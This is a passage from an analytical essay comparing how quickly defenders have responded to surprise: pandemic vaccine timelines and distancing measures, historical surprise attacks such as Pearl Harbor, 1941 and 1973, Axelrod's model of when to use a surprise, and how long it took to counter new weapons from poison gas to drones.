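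Many experts had doubted the Mission before this test. *Pandemic preparedness and response* (Pencelli, Clemens and colleagues, 2025) reports a late-2023 survey of 85 specialists in vaccines and public health. In it, 34 percent believed the Mission would succeed and 46 percent were skeptical. Confidence was twice as high among respondents from low- and middle-income countries (52 percent) as among those from high-income countries (26 percent).

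All 85 worried about lasting funding. Most also thought it would be hard to build enough factories around the world, because money tends to run out between pandemics and factories without regular work lose their trained staff. Kim and colleagues propose keeping factories and staff busy with ordinary vaccines and signing contracts that reserve capacity for emergencies. This seems sensible, but someone would still have to pay for that capacity in years without an emergency.

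Some respondents pointed out that a full efficacy trial can't finish within 100 days. Regulators would have to decide on less evidence, such as a marker in volunteers' blood that is known to indicate protection. In the survey, 94 percent thought that finding such a marker for a new disease in time would be difficult or impossible. Respondents also disagreed about when the 100 days begin. Suggestions ranged from the publication of a genome to proof of sustained spread between people, which can be weeks apart.

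The 100-day target currently looks achievable for a pathogen if a tested candidate vaccine is already available. For other pathogens, CEPI's own staff expect a vaccine to take longer, and the Bundibugyo outbreak suggests that their estimates are optimistic.

### Buying time without a vaccine

Uganda also had an outbreak of Bundibugyo Ebola in 2026 and ended it without an approved vaccine. Gavi's *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* credits health authorities with moving fast after laboratory tests confirmed the first cases in May. Ebola spreads mainly through direct contact with the body fluids of people who are sick or have died, so isolating patients and monitoring their contacts can stop it. COVID-19 was much harder to contain because people could spread it through the air before they felt ill.

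Epidemiologists describe the effect of such measures with the *reproduction number*, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak shrinks when this number is below 1. If each round of infection takes five days and the reproduction number is 2, 100 new cases in one round grow to about 410,000 new cases in the round 60 days later. If distancing and masks lower the reproduction number to 1.2, that later round has only about 900 new cases.

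Slowing an epidemic helps even if most people eventually catch the disease. Fewer patients need a hospital bed at the same time, so hospitals' spare capacity lasts longer. Doctors also have time to find better treatments. In June 2020, British researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades, reduced deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. Hospitals already had the drug, and the announcement came nearly six months before the first authorized vaccine dose.

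The delay from border controls helps most if a vaccine arrives before it ends. New Zealand kept COVID-19 largely out until most of its people had been vaccinated, and most of its deaths from the disease came after 2021. Without a vaccine in time, the delay can do little to reduce total infections. In models by Mummert and colleagues, cutting the number of initial influenza infections in the United States, as border controls might have done, barely changed how many people eventually caught the disease.

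Stockpiled drugs can also be less useful in practice than expected. Norway had stored 1.6 million courses of antiviral drugs for fewer than five million people and let pharmacists supply them without a doctor's prescription. de Blasio and colleagues estimate that the drugs prevented 37,000 cases of influenza, about as many as starting vaccination half a week earlier would have prevented. In a survey they cite, 37 percent of buyers had bought the drugs to keep at home for later.

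Restrictions on daily life deprive people of income and time with their families, and researchers have linked school closures to learning losses that may widen social inequality for years. In Barnsley and colleagues' scenario with an early vaccine and an early end to restrictions, schools would have been fully open for about five more weeks in the average country. People also tire of restrictions and stop following them, which limits how long a government can use them to wait for a vaccine.

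Testing can show who is infected, so that fewer uninfected people have to stay home. But tests have to be ready early. In February 2020, many of the first test kits the US government sent to laboratories did not work properly, and the country lost several weeks in which it might have found more of its first cases.

### What a deliberate release could change

A deliberate release could give defenders less time than these natural outbreaks did, partly because it could start in several places at once. Countries far from the start of an outbreak usually get some warning. Norway, for example, confirmed its first cases of pandemic influenza in May 2009 and had about five months to prepare before its main wave in October. If an outbreak began in many countries at once, few would get that warning, and all would need the same tests, doses and specialists at the same time.

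Mummert and colleagues' result suggests that starting with more infections would change an epidemic's timing more than its eventual size. But timing largely determines how much a vaccine can help. An outbreak that starts with eight times as many infections is three doublings ahead, or about a month at the pace of Norway's 2009 wave. A delay of only two weeks would have made Norway's vaccination campaign nearly useless.

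An attacker could also choose a pathogen against which existing vaccines, drugs or tests work poorly. The stored candidates that make a 100-day response possible might then not help, and developers would need the 200 to 230 days that Kim and colleagues estimate for an unfamiliar pathogen. An attacker still at large could release a different pathogen once a vaccine became available. Such plans might well fail, since nobody can be sure in advance how a new pathogen will spread among people, but defenders could not count on that.

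Isolation, distancing, good masks and clean air depend much less on knowing the exact pathogen, though masks and air filters help only if it spreads through the air. If a vaccine took 230 days, people would need these measures for longer than that, because they would still have to wait for their own dose. Almost half the world waited more than a year after the first COVID-19 vaccination for theirs.

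## Which states survived a surprise attack, and why?

An attacker can achieve surprise without a new weapon. The states struck by Japan's carrier planes, Germany's tanks and Israel's jets knew about those weapons but misjudged when, where or how the attack would come. Defenders in such cases rarely need to invent a countermeasure, because they already have ships, tanks and aircraft of their own. The lag is the time they need to get enough of them into the fight.

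### How often surprise succeeds

Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, lists 13 twentieth-century wars that opened with an attempt at surprise, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Every attempt achieved surprise. Gat presents the list as complete, but it omits Germany's invasion of Denmark and Norway in April 1940, which also surprised its victims.

One objection is that an attacker can wait until its target relaxes. Gat gives this little weight, but it limits what the count can show. If a state calls off an attack because its target is alert, there is no war to count. Israel went on alert in the spring of 1973, and no attack came until October. If the alert made Egypt wait, the warning worked, but the count can't include it. The 13 cases show that attackers are good at choosing their moment, but they are much weaker evidence about whether staying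 alert is useful. There has also been at least one clear exception since, when American intelligence announced Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine days in advance.

Success at the start often didn't last. By a rough count, only four of the 13 attackers ended up with most of what they wanted: Japan in 1904, China against India in 1962, Israel in 1967 and the Soviet Union in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Six lost whatever they had gained, and three had mixed results. *Backfire* (Helfstein 2011) found that surprise attacks between 1950 and 1990 usually caught the victim unprepared but rarely achieved the attacker's larger aims. The victims fought back anyway, and the most damaging surprises led to especially bloody wars. Helfstein explains this by arguing that people take risks after a large loss that they would otherwise avoid. The link may also exist partly because states planning large wars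 are likely to open them with large attacks.

Surprise also wears off quickly. Wirtz, in *Theory of Surprise*, describes it as temporarily removing the opponent from the battlefield, which lets a weak attacker do things that would be hopeless against an alert enemy. At Pearl Harbor, Japan lost nine aircraft in its first wave and 20 in its second, even though the first had already damaged the island's defenses. On September 11, 2001, passengers on the fourth hijacked airliner learned by phone what had happened to the others. They attacked the hijackers 71 minutes after the first plane hit the World Trade Center, but by then the other three planes had reached their targets.

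### Why warnings fail

Victims of surprise have usually had plenty of warning. Betts argues in *Surprise Attack* (1982) that intelligence services generally warn political leaders, but the leaders don't believe them. Stalin had many reports of German plans in 1941, but he thought he could avert an attack by not provoking Germany.

Disbelieving a warning is less foolish than it looks in hindsight. Suppose an attack comes once in ten years, and analysts have a 90 percent chance of raising the alarm in the week before it and a 5 percent chance in any other week. Over ten years they will raise about 26 false alarms and at most one true one, so only about one alarm in 30 is real. Eli Zeira, who headed Israeli military intelligence in 1973, compared the problem to two parrots, one that predicts war every day and one that never does. Few people would still trust the parrot that predicts war after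 thousands of peaceful days.

Visible preparations don't prove that an attack is coming either, because they also fit a bluff, an exercise or fear of being attacked. American and Kuwaiti officials saw Iraq's army gather on the border in 1990 and thought Iraq was only pressing its claim to an oil field. By 1973, Egypt had been holding exercises along the Suez Canal for years. *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory* (Cohen and Davis, 2012) reports that Israeli and American intelligence both considered an Arab attack illogical because Israel was so much stronger. Modern War Institute's *Surprise, Surprise* points out that deception works best on people who already hold such a belief, because the attacker only has to confirm it.

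Desperation can help the weaker side. Wirtz builds on the strategist Michael Handel's paradox that the riskier a plan looks, the less the victim expects it, and the less risky it becomes.

A defense that works only with a specific warning is therefore unreliable. States can't keep their whole army mobilized, but they can take precautions small enough to repeat at every false alarm. In the week before the 1973 war, Israeli intelligence still thought an attack unlikely, but the army sent another brigade to the Golan Heights, the high ground facing Syria, raising the number of tanks there from 77 to 177. Gat credits this brigade, and an earlier decision to station a reserve brigade closer to the front, with saving the Golan.

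### Five defenders

The table compares three defenders who recovered with two who did not. A response counts as effective if it stopped or reversed the attacker's advance.

| Defender and date of attack | Initial loss | Time to an effective response | Reserve | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, December 7, 1941 | 2,403 people killed, 8 battleships sunk or damaged, 188 aircraft destroyed | 6 months | Carriers at sea; shipyards and factories beyond Japan's reach | Won the war |
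| Soviet Union, June 22, 1941 | About 1,200 aircraft on the first day; about 3 million soldiers killed, captured or missing by the end of the year | 5½ months | Territory, trained reservists, industry in the east, allies | Won the war, with about 27 million dead |
| Israel, October 6, 1973 | The line along the Suez Canal, much of the southern Golan, more than half of some 290 tanks in Sinai | 4 days on the Golan, 10 in Sinai | Reservists at home, the Sinai desert, American supplies | Drove Syria back and crossed the canal; about 2,700 soldiers killed |
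| France, May 10, 1940 | Front broken on the fourth day, best armies encircled on the eleventh | None in 43 days | British ally, navy, empire | Armistice and occupation |
| Egyptian air force, June 5, 1967 | About 300 aircraft, most of its combat strength, on the first day | None in the six-day war | Few aircraft out of reach; Soviet replacements after the war | Egypt lost Sinai; the air force was useless for the rest of the war |

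Germany surprised France by sending seven of its ten tank divisions through the forests of the Ardennes, where French commanders did not expect a fast armored attack. By Gat's definition this was not a strategic surprise, because France had already been at war for eight months.

Egypt's air force failed in the 1967 war, but the Egyptian state survived, so the result depends on which one counts as the defender. The Soviet Union replaced most of the aircraft, Egypt attacked across the Suez Canal in 1973, and it later regained Sinai by treaty.

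### Did reserve matter more than speed?

Speed of response alone can't explain which states survived. After being attacked, the United States took 179 days to win a decisive battle, at Midway in June 1942, and the Soviet Union took 166 days to launch its counteroffensive at Moscow. Both periods were about four times as long as France lasted before its defeat.

The Soviet Union did not do much better than France in the first week. German troops took Minsk, about 300 kilometers inside the Soviet border, on the seventh day. An advance of that length from Sedan, where the Germans broke through the French front, would have reached Paris. But Moscow was about 700 kilometers beyond Minsk. While the Germans covered that distance, the Soviet Union called up millions of reservists and moved more than 1,500 factories east. In August 1941 Franz Halder, chief of staff of the German army, wrote in his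 diary that planners had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360.

The American reserve was even safer. Japan could not reach the mainland shipyards, where the US Navy had ordered 11 large aircraft carriers in 1940. Six of the eight battleships at Pearl Harbor also returned to service. The response was faster by luck, because none of the Pacific Fleet's three carriers was in port that morning. If Japan had sunk them, the United States could hardly have won at Midway in June 1942. It would probably still have won the war once the new carriers arrived from 1943. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack, had warned his government that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow.

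The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between Britain and France. Their armies were defeated together in May 1940, and the British left behind nearly 2,500 guns and more than 60,000 vehicles. German tanks could reach Paris by land, but the Channel and Britain's largely intact navy and air force kept them out of Britain and gave it time to rearm.

In 1973, Israel had room to retreat in Sinai but little on the Golan. Its first large counterattack in Sinai, on October 8, failed badly, partly because Egyptian infantry had guided anti-tank missiles. Israel had time to recover because some 200 kilometers of desert lay between the Suez Canal and its pre-1967 border. The Golan is only about 25 kilometers wide, with Israeli villages below it, so reservists had to arrive within about a day, and they did.

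France fits the explanation worst. It had more territory and industry than Israel and more tanks than Germany, and an ally's troops fought beside its own. Its fleet was undefeated, and its government could have carried on the war from Algeria. If these advantages had decided the outcome, France should have lasted far longer than 43 days.

A state can have a large reserve and still lose because it is too slow, or unwilling, to use it. Much of the French reserve could not reach the fight in time. General Gamelin, the French commander, had sent an army toward the Netherlands that he might have kept as a central reserve. When Churchill asked him on May 16 where the strategic reserve was, Gamelin said there was none. At Sedan, a French counterattack planned for the night of May 13 began only the next morning, after German tanks had started to cross the river. The French cabinet later decided against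 moving overseas to continue the war.

One could save the explanation by counting only the reserve that a defender can use before it loses something essential. That is probably right, but the explanation then depends on speed as well as the size of the reserve. It also risks becoming circular, because after any defeat someone can say that the reserve was not usable. The test is fair only if we estimate the reserve and the time needed to move it as a planner would have to before the attack.

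Allies help only if they act in time. *Overcoming the Effects of a Surprise Attack* (Laaneste 2020) compares three states that overcame an attack (South Korea in 1950, Egypt in 1956 and Israel in 1973) with three that failed (Egypt in 1967, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in Crimea in 2014). In 1956, Israel, Britain and France beat Egypt's forces, but American and Soviet pressure made the attackers withdraw. In 1967, Egypt's Soviet ally sent new aircraft too late for the war. South Korea lost its capital in three days and most of its territory within weeks, but survived because American and other foreign troops held a corner of the peninsula. In a more extreme case, Iraq overran Kuwait in about two days, and a coalition restored it seven months later.

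Preparation can help a state that lost to one attack survive a later one. Ukraine lost Crimea almost without a fight in 2014. In 2022 it stopped a much larger invasion short of Kyiv, which surprised most observers. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, say those observers had overlooked Ukraine's eight years of preparation. Ukraine's leaders had doubted the final warning, but the preparation did not depend on their believing it.

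### Losses that nobody can replace

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked Russia's long-range bombers with 117 small drones, launched from trucks parked near the air bases. One base was more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. Small drones were already familiar, but launching them from so close to the bases was a surprise. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about ten.

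Even ten bombers would be less than a tenth of Russia's fleet, and Russia fired another large missile barrage at Ukraine within the week. But Russia can't buy replacements. Its factories stopped building the Tu-95 and the Tu-22M3, the main types Ukraine hit, in the early 1990s, and they build the newer Tu-160 only a few at a time.

The attack also showed that a state can lose a reserve when an attacker finds a new way to reach it. Distance had protected Soviet factories in 1941, and Russia had moved some bombers to remote bases to escape earlier drone attacks. But distance offered little protection once trucks could carry the drones close to the bases.

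A defender who can rebuild may survive any number of attacks if enough time passes between them. Without replacements, the losses add up no matter how far apart the attacks are. About a dozen attacks as successful as the one in June 2025 would leave Russia with hardly any of these bombers.

### Why attackers save their surprises

Ukraine spent a year and a half preparing an operation that would probably work only once, since Russia could start searching trucks afterwards. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) treats the choice of when to use such a method as a general problem that applies equally to broken codes, double agents and new weapons. Britain, for example, controlled Germany's spies on its soil during the Second World War. It let them send many accurate reports to build trust, then used them in 1944 to mislead Germany about where the Allies would land in France.

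Axelrod illustrates the choice of when to use a surprise with a die game in which higher rolls mean higher stakes and waiting costs money. On average, a player who uses the surprise on any roll earns $7, one who waits for a three or higher earns $8.25, which is the best result, and one who waits for a six loses $3.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapt the model to attacks on computers. *Stealth* (S) is the chance that a method still works next year if the attacker uses it now. *Persistence* (P) is the chance that it still works next year if the attacker leaves it alone. The attacker chooses a threshold and acts only when the stakes are at least that high. If p is the chance of such stakes in a given year, G the average gain when the attacker acts, and w the value today of a dollar next year, the method is worth

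V = pG / [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)]

If P = 0.8, S = 0.4, w = 0.9, and stakes from 1 to 6 are equally likely, an attacker who always acts has p = 1 and G = 3.5, so the method is worth 3.5 / 0.64, or about 5.5. If the attacker waits for stakes of 3 or higher, p is 2/3, G is 4.5, and the value rises to 3 / 0.52, or about 5.8.

The gain from waiting is small here, but it grows when a few events matter far more than the rest, as they do in war. Suppose a method works only once (S = 0), has a 90 percent chance of lasting another year unused, and w is again 0.9. If the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, the attacker does best to wait for 16 or 32, which means leaving the method unused in two years out of three. The method is then worth 17.4, compared with 10.5 if the attacker uses it at the first opportunity.

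A defender will underestimate an opponent if it judges by these quiet years, or by minor attacks that use less valuable methods. Axelrod warns that leaders may be most overconfident in their predictions when the stakes become large. Better surveillance may make deception easier, perhaps because people trust surveillance more as it improves. Egypt's exercises along the canal had a similar effect, since each one that ended peacefully made the next look harmless.

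Under the model, a quiet opponent may be saving a surprise attack or may have nothing to use. Some attackers also have no reason to wait under the model. A criminal who steals credit card numbers gains about as much this year as next, so the best policy is to use a method as soon as possible and for as long as possible. Criminal attacks are therefore a poor guide to what hostile states may be holding back.

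Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, a worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. They infer that its persistence was low, because it relied on four zero-days (secret software flaws), and that its makers therefore had to hurry. The evidence for low persistence is weak. If outsiders find each secret flaw independently, at the RAND sample's rate of 5.7 percent a year, the chance that all four stay secret for a year is 0.943 to the fourth power, or 79 percent. Stealth explains the early use better. The worm went undetected for 17 months, and with persistence at 0.8 and stealth nearly as high, the best choice in the model is to use a method right away, even for small stakes.

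Stored exploits may stay usable for less time now that AI tools help more people find the same flaws. If so, the model predicts that states will use them sooner and for less important purposes. That could mean more attacks in the near term but fewer exploits left for a major war.

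## How long did it take to counter a new weapon?

Tanks and reservists help only against an attack they can stop. Against a new weapon, a defender may also have to find out how it works, invent a countermeasure and supply it to everyone at risk. The table covers seven famous cases and measures time from the weapon's first effective use, because armies usually keep secret when they could first have used it.

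| Weapon | First effective use | First working countermeasure | General deployment | Losses in the meantime | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | April 22, 1915 | Soaked cotton pads, early May 1915 | Box respirators for all British troops at the front, early 1917 | 800–1,400 killed in the first attack, over 1,000 British in later gas clouds | No device |
| German submarines | February 1, 1917 | Ocean convoys, May 10, 1917 | Autumn 1917 | Nearly 2 million tons of shipping by the end of April | Slow adoption |
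| German submarines off the US coast | January 12, 1942 | Coastal convoys, May 14, 1942 | July–September 1942 | 585 ships by the end of July | Slow adoption, few escorts |
| Magnetic mine | Early fall 1939 | Magnetic sweeping, January 4, 1940 | From March 1940 | Up to 430,000 tons by the end of March, including other mines | Unknown trigger |
| Guided anti-tank missile | October 6, 1973 | New tactics, within about a week | Later that month | A disputed share of several hundred tanks | Crews did not understand it |
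| V-1 flying bomb | June 13, 1944 | Fighters at once, coastal guns in mid-July | August 1944 | About 6,000 people killed | Guns in the wrong place, new equipment scarce |
| V-2 rocket | September 8, 1944 | None | None | About 2,700 people killed in Britain | No device |

### Finding out how the weapon works

A magnetic mine lies on the seabed and explodes when it detects the slight distortion that a steel ship causes in the earth's magnetic field. Ordinary minesweepers, which cut the cables of floating mines, can't remove it. Britain had used magnetic mines itself in 1918 and was testing ways to sweep them in August 1939. But *Minesweeping in the Second World War* (Stanley, 2020) reports that funding for a ship to set off the mines had been cut from that year's naval budget.

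By early October, mines were hitting ships in channels that minesweepers had repeatedly cleared, so the navy knew what kind of mine it faced, but not exactly what change in the magnetic field set it off. *Actions involving Mine Warfare and Mine Vessels* reports that in November alone, mines of all kinds sank 27 ships and almost closed the Thames to shipping.

The navy learned how the mines worked because a German aircraft dropped some on mudflats at the mouth of the Thames, where a naval team defused one on November 23. Forty-two days later, a converted coal ship with a 450-ton electromagnet in its bow set off its first mine, 40 yards away. The navy soon replaced this method with a safer one, in which minesweepers towed floating cables and sent pulses of current through them. In March 1940 it decided to fit this equipment to every minesweeper that could carry it. Ships also received electric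 coils that canceled much of their magnetism. Mines remained dangerous for the rest of the war, but less so than in those first months.

Germany kept changing the trigger. In May 1940 it introduced mines that responded to the opposite magnetic polarity, so minesweepers had to sweep each channel twice. By August some mines exploded only after several ships had passed. In October Germany introduced the acoustic mine, which responded to the noise of a ship. The British found one ashore in Wales later that month, and by the end of the year many minesweepers carried a vibrating hammer to set off acoustic mines. This second unknown trigger took less than three months to counter, but the British again depended on finding a stray mine.

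Israeli tank crews had a similar problem in October 1973, when Egyptian infantry attacked them with the Sagger, a wire-guided Soviet missile that a soldier steered with a joystick. Israeli intelligence knew about the missile, but few crews had trained against it. The tanks also often attacked without infantry or artillery support.

The Sagger flew at about 120 meters per second, so it took 25 seconds to reach its maximum range of three kilometers, and its operator had to steer it the whole way. Within days, Israeli tank crews were posting lookouts, swerving when they saw a launch and firing at the place it came from. Shells landing near the operator could spoil his aim. On October 14 Israel beat back a large Egyptian tank attack with few losses, but the battle is weak evidence for the new tactics because many of the Egyptian tanks had moved beyond the cover of their own missiles.

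A device to counter the missile took much longer. Reactive armor, which uses small explosive charges to disrupt an incoming warhead, first protected Israeli tanks in combat in 1982, nine years after the tactics came into use. The threat that the tactics countered was also smaller than the missile's reputation suggests, because most estimates attribute only a minority of Israel's tank losses in 1973 to guided missiles.

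### Building a device

Chemists understood chlorine well in 1915, but Allied soldiers had no masks. On April 22, German troops near Ypres in Belgium released 150 tonnes of the gas and let the wind carry it over the French trenches. Jones, in *Edward Harrison, who gave his life developing protection against poison gas*, puts the dead at between 800 and 1,400, far below the 5,000 that Allied propaganda claimed. At least two German deserters had warned the French and shown them simple masks. The French did not expect much from the attack because earlier experiments with chemicals had failed. British and Indian troops had not noticed the irritant in the shells Germany fired at them in October 1914.

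Chlorine reacts easily with other substances, so the first countermeasure was a simple cotton pad soaked in a chemical such as washing soda. Scientific American's *Defense against Poison Gas, 1915* quotes a report from that June that more than a million pads went to the front toward the end of April but did not work well. The National Archives describes an army report from the same month in which gas incapacitated men wearing pads within five minutes, although army doctors wanted at least 20 minutes of protection.

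Even so, Jones credits British soldiers wearing such pads with holding nine further chlorine attacks to small gains. The pads apparently kept most of a trench's defenders in place, though they did not keep every man safe. Training made a large difference. *Gas and flame in modern warfare* (Auld, 1918), a British gas officer's memoir, describes a well-drilled regiment that went through the thickest part of a gas cloud on May 24 almost unharmed, while the battalions on either side suffered serious losses. Other soldiers dipped their pads in water, which washed the chemicals out, and a few reached the doctors with their masks strapped across their chests.

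The British were then lucky with the weather. The wind in Flanders blew toward the German lines about three quarters of the time, and Auld recalls no gas attacks from early June until December. In those six months the British replaced the pads with chemically treated hoods and prepared for gases that Germany had not yet used. When the Germans released phosgene, which is far more poisonous than chlorine, in December 1915, British troops already had an improved hood.

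High concentrations of gas could still get through the cloth. Royal Irish's *16th (Irish) Division Gassed, Battle of Hulluch* reports 1,260 gas casualties in a single division in April 1916. A better mask needed a filter of chemical granules. The granules crumbled into choking dust unless they were hardened, but hardening stopped them from absorbing gas. After 49 attempts, the chemist Edward Harrison found a formula that worked. The army began issuing his compact box respirator to everyone in August 1916, 16 months after the first attack, and by early 1917 every British soldier at the front had one.

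In July 1917 Germany introduced mustard gas, which burns the skin as well as the lungs, so a mask could not fully protect a soldier. Mustard gas injured more British soldiers than all other gases combined, though it killed a smaller share of its victims.

The British countered the V-1 much faster, partly because they had a head start. Allied engineers had been working since 1940 on the proximity fuse, a radio device that explodes a shell when it gets close to an aircraft. They had also developed radar that could aim guns automatically. In mid-July 1944, a month after the first V-1 attack, the British moved their guns from the edge of London to the coast. There the gunners could fire without hitting their own fighters, and the bombs they hit fell into the sea. The defenders had their best day 76 days after the first attack, on August 28. The effort took about four years if measured from the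 start of work on the fuse.

None of this equipment could stop the V-2, which hit the ground at more than twice the speed of sound. The rockets fell on Britain for 200 days, until Allied armies forced the Germans to abandon the launch sites in March 1945. British intelligence came closest to a countermeasure by having the German spies it controlled send false reports of where the rockets landed, which may have caused some rockets to fall short of central London. The first attempts to shoot down ballistic missiles in combat came in 1991, when American Patriot missiles were fired at Iraqi Scuds. Experts still disagree about how many they hit.

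### Adopting an answer that already existed

Convoys, groups of merchant ships escorted by warships, were at least four centuries old when Britain needed them in 1917. German submarines had been sinking merchant ships since 1914. They began attacking without restrictions on February 1, 1917, and in April they sank 860,334 tons of shipping, the most in any month of the war, according to Roads to the Great War (2022). The first ocean convoy sailed on May 10.

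*Naval Operations* (Newbolt, 1931), the official British history, explains the delay. In November 1916 Admiral Jellicoe told ministers that a convoy made too big a target and that merchant ships could not stay close enough together for a few destroyers to protect them. Experienced merchant captains later agreed that their ships could not keep formation. In January 1917 a navy pamphlet advised against convoys wherever submarines might attack.

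The navy was wrong to think that a convoy made an easier target. Suppose a submarine can see ten miles in every direction. It will find a lone ship that passes anywhere within a strip 20 miles wide, or a convoy two miles across within a strip 22 miles wide. Its chance of finding a convoy of thirty ships is therefore only 10 percent higher than its chance of finding any one lone ship, but thirty ships sailing separately give it thirty chances. If it sinks every lone ship it finds but only three ships in a convoy, the convoy will lose on average about a ninth as many ships as the thirty would sailing separately.

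The shortage of destroyers was real, but the navy had exaggerated it. Official figures showed about 5,000 ships a week entering or leaving British ports, but fewer than 300 of them were ocean-going. The navy also could not count on assembling convoys in American ports while the United States was neutral, until April. So some of the delay may have been unavoidable.

Convoys soon worked, but organizing enough of them took time. According to the British government's report on 1917, which *British Shipping Records* summarizes, more than 90 percent of Atlantic shipping sailed in convoys, which lost only 0.58 percent of their ships. Newbolt describes serious losses until October and dates the end of the danger to March 1918, when shipyards began to replace ships faster than the Germans sank them.

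When German submarines began attacking shipping off the American east coast in January 1942, the United States had this history to learn from, and Britain had been running convoys again since 1939. Only five submarines began the attack, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Admiral Ernest J. King*. The US Navy still took 122 days from the first sinking to start regular coastal convoys. NDU Press (2023) counts 585 ships sunk in US waters from January to July, and HistoryNet puts the campaign's death toll at more than 6,800.

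NDU Press blames American ineptitude. *Heavy Sinkings on East Coast of United States*, a US Navy report, says the navy understood that convoys were the only solution but had too few escorts, because it also needed them in the Pacific and for convoys to Britain. This explanation is partly convincing. The navy had 68 ships available for antisubmarine work in the area in April and 134 in July, and Britain lent it ten corvettes and 24 armed trawlers. But American commanders also believed that a weakly protected convoy was worse than none, as some British admirals had in 1917.

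Once the convoys started, sinkings along the east coast fell from more than 150,000 tons in March to 23,000 in May. The submarines moved to the Gulf of Mexico, where an average of about four at a time sank 41 ships in May. In the same way, Schneier's bank robber could always go to a town without a police car. Total losses fell only after the navy extended the convoys to the Gulf and the Caribbean.

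The navy report has figures that show how much convoys mattered.

| American waters, 1942 | January–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of submarines | 30 | 50 |
| Share of ships in convoy | 40% | 80% |
| Lone ships sunk per month | 20% | 33% |
| Convoyed ships sunk per month | 4% | 6% |
| All ships sunk per month | 13.6% | 11.4% |

The last row follows from the three above it. Sailing became more dangerous both for lone ships and for ships in convoy, but the overall loss rate fell because many more ships sailed in convoy, which was safer. About 600 ships were at sea at any time, so submarines sank about 68 a month in the later period. If the share of ships in convoy had stayed at 40 percent, the same loss rates would have meant 133 sinkings a month. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of convoys, because submarines with more lone ships to chase would have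 sunk a smaller share of them.

### Weeks in Ukraine, years elsewhere

The cycle has been much faster in the war in Ukraine. In the summer of 2025, the drone expert Samuel Bendett concluded that Russia and Ukraine were developing new drones and countermeasures every two weeks to three months, according to CEPA, an American research institute.

That fall, Russian armored vehicles began advancing in thick fog because most Ukrainian drones had ordinary cameras that couldn't see through it. Ukraine switched many of its drones to thermal cameras, which detect heat. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day in early December and fell to about four by the end of the month. The timing is consistent with the thermal cameras slowing the advance, but Russia's some 35,000 casualties in December may also have contributed.

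Norsk Luftvern's *The Offence Sets the Agenda* claims that ground-based air defense has answered new threats only after five to ten years. The article is an AI-assisted blog post, and some of its examples don't fit that claim. It dates the nuclear bomber threat to about 1949 and the first American missile against it to 1953, four years later. It also says that Britain answered the V-1 within months. For ballistic missiles, it counts about ten years from Iraq's Scud attacks in 1991 to an improved Patriot, but by 1991 the Scud had already been in service for three decades.

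Its explanation for slow responses is more convincing than its figures. Governments usually want to see a threat in combat before they pay for a defense. The project must then wait for a budget, and engineers need years to build the system. *The Quick and the Dead* (Clark, Crone and Patt, 2026) describes similar obstacles in the American military, where security reviews add weeks, moving money adds months and formal approvals add years.

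War removes some of these obstacles, but much of the contrast comes from comparing changes to existing drones, such as adding a thermal camera or using a new radio frequency, with the development of new air defense missiles.

The Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone, allows a fairer comparison. Russia began using it on a large scale in the fall of 2022. Ukraine shot down many of them from the start, but often with missiles that cost far more than the drones. By 2025, almost three years later, Ukraine was also using cheap interceptor drones. An essay from the Hoover Institution puts the price of one model at about $3,000, compared with more than $50,000 for a Shahed. Western companies were still announcing low-cost interceptors in July 2026, and most of these were only concepts. Ukraine therefore seems to have gotten an affordable defense at least a year sooner, and probably several years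 sooner, because it was at war, but it still needed years.

Being at war doesn't guarantee a fast response, either. *Stopgap Weapons as a Feature of Warfare* describes long delays in producing enough countermeasures to roadside bombs in Iraq, where American soldiers protected their vehicles with scrap metal. Even during the war, the offices that bought the soldiers' equipment largely kept to peacetime procedures.

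### What helps a defender recover?

Michael Handel, in *Technological Surprise in War* (1987), defines technological surprise broadly enough to include a known weapon used in a new way. The victim may not know about the weapon or may have no countermeasure ready. Handel argues that these surprises have rarely decided wars. Attackers often use a new weapon in small numbers, or before their own forces know how to exploit it, which gives the victim time to respond. At Ypres, for example, gas opened a large gap in the French line, but the Germans had too few troops ready to go through it. The atomic bomb is the obvious exception, since a small number was enough.

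Waiting for larger numbers is also risky because, as in Axelrod's model, the secret may not last. Testing the weapon in battle teaches both the attacker and the victim how to use it. This dilemma should be weaker for weapons that an attacker can copy cheaply and test in private.

In *On Flexibility* (2011), the Israeli officer Meir Finkel argues that armies should spend less effort predicting the next surprise and more on being able to recover from any surprise. He recommends a doctrine that takes defense as seriously as attack, a varied mix of units and equipment, commanders who can improvise, and a quick way to spread lessons from one unit to the rest. Israel's experience with the Sagger missile illustrates the importance of a varied mix and of spreading lessons quickly. Its army had relied too heavily on tanks, so it lacked the infantry and artillery that could best deal with it, but its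 crews passed on what they learned within days.

A flexible army is varied, so it will be less well equipped for the war its planners expect. Flexibility also works better when the defender already has something useful against the new weapon. Britain, for example, could not have stopped the V-2 by reorganizing its antiaircraft guns.

Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that new weapons matter less than how armies fight. He describes tactics that armies developed during the First World War to survive modern firepower. Soldiers spread out, use cover, move in small groups and advance while other units fire at the enemy to limit return fire. Armies that do this well lose far fewer people to new weapons than armies that don't. In the spring of 1918, German troops used such tactics and few new weapons to break through British lines that had seemed almost impossible to cross.

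Biddle pointed out in 2023 that tank losses in Ukraine were not unusual by the standards of the world wars. Drones have become much more numerous and deadly since then, so his evidence is somewhat out of date, but his argument may still hold. The Hoover Institution essay similarly notes that drones can destroy vehicles and kill soldiers but can't hold territory.

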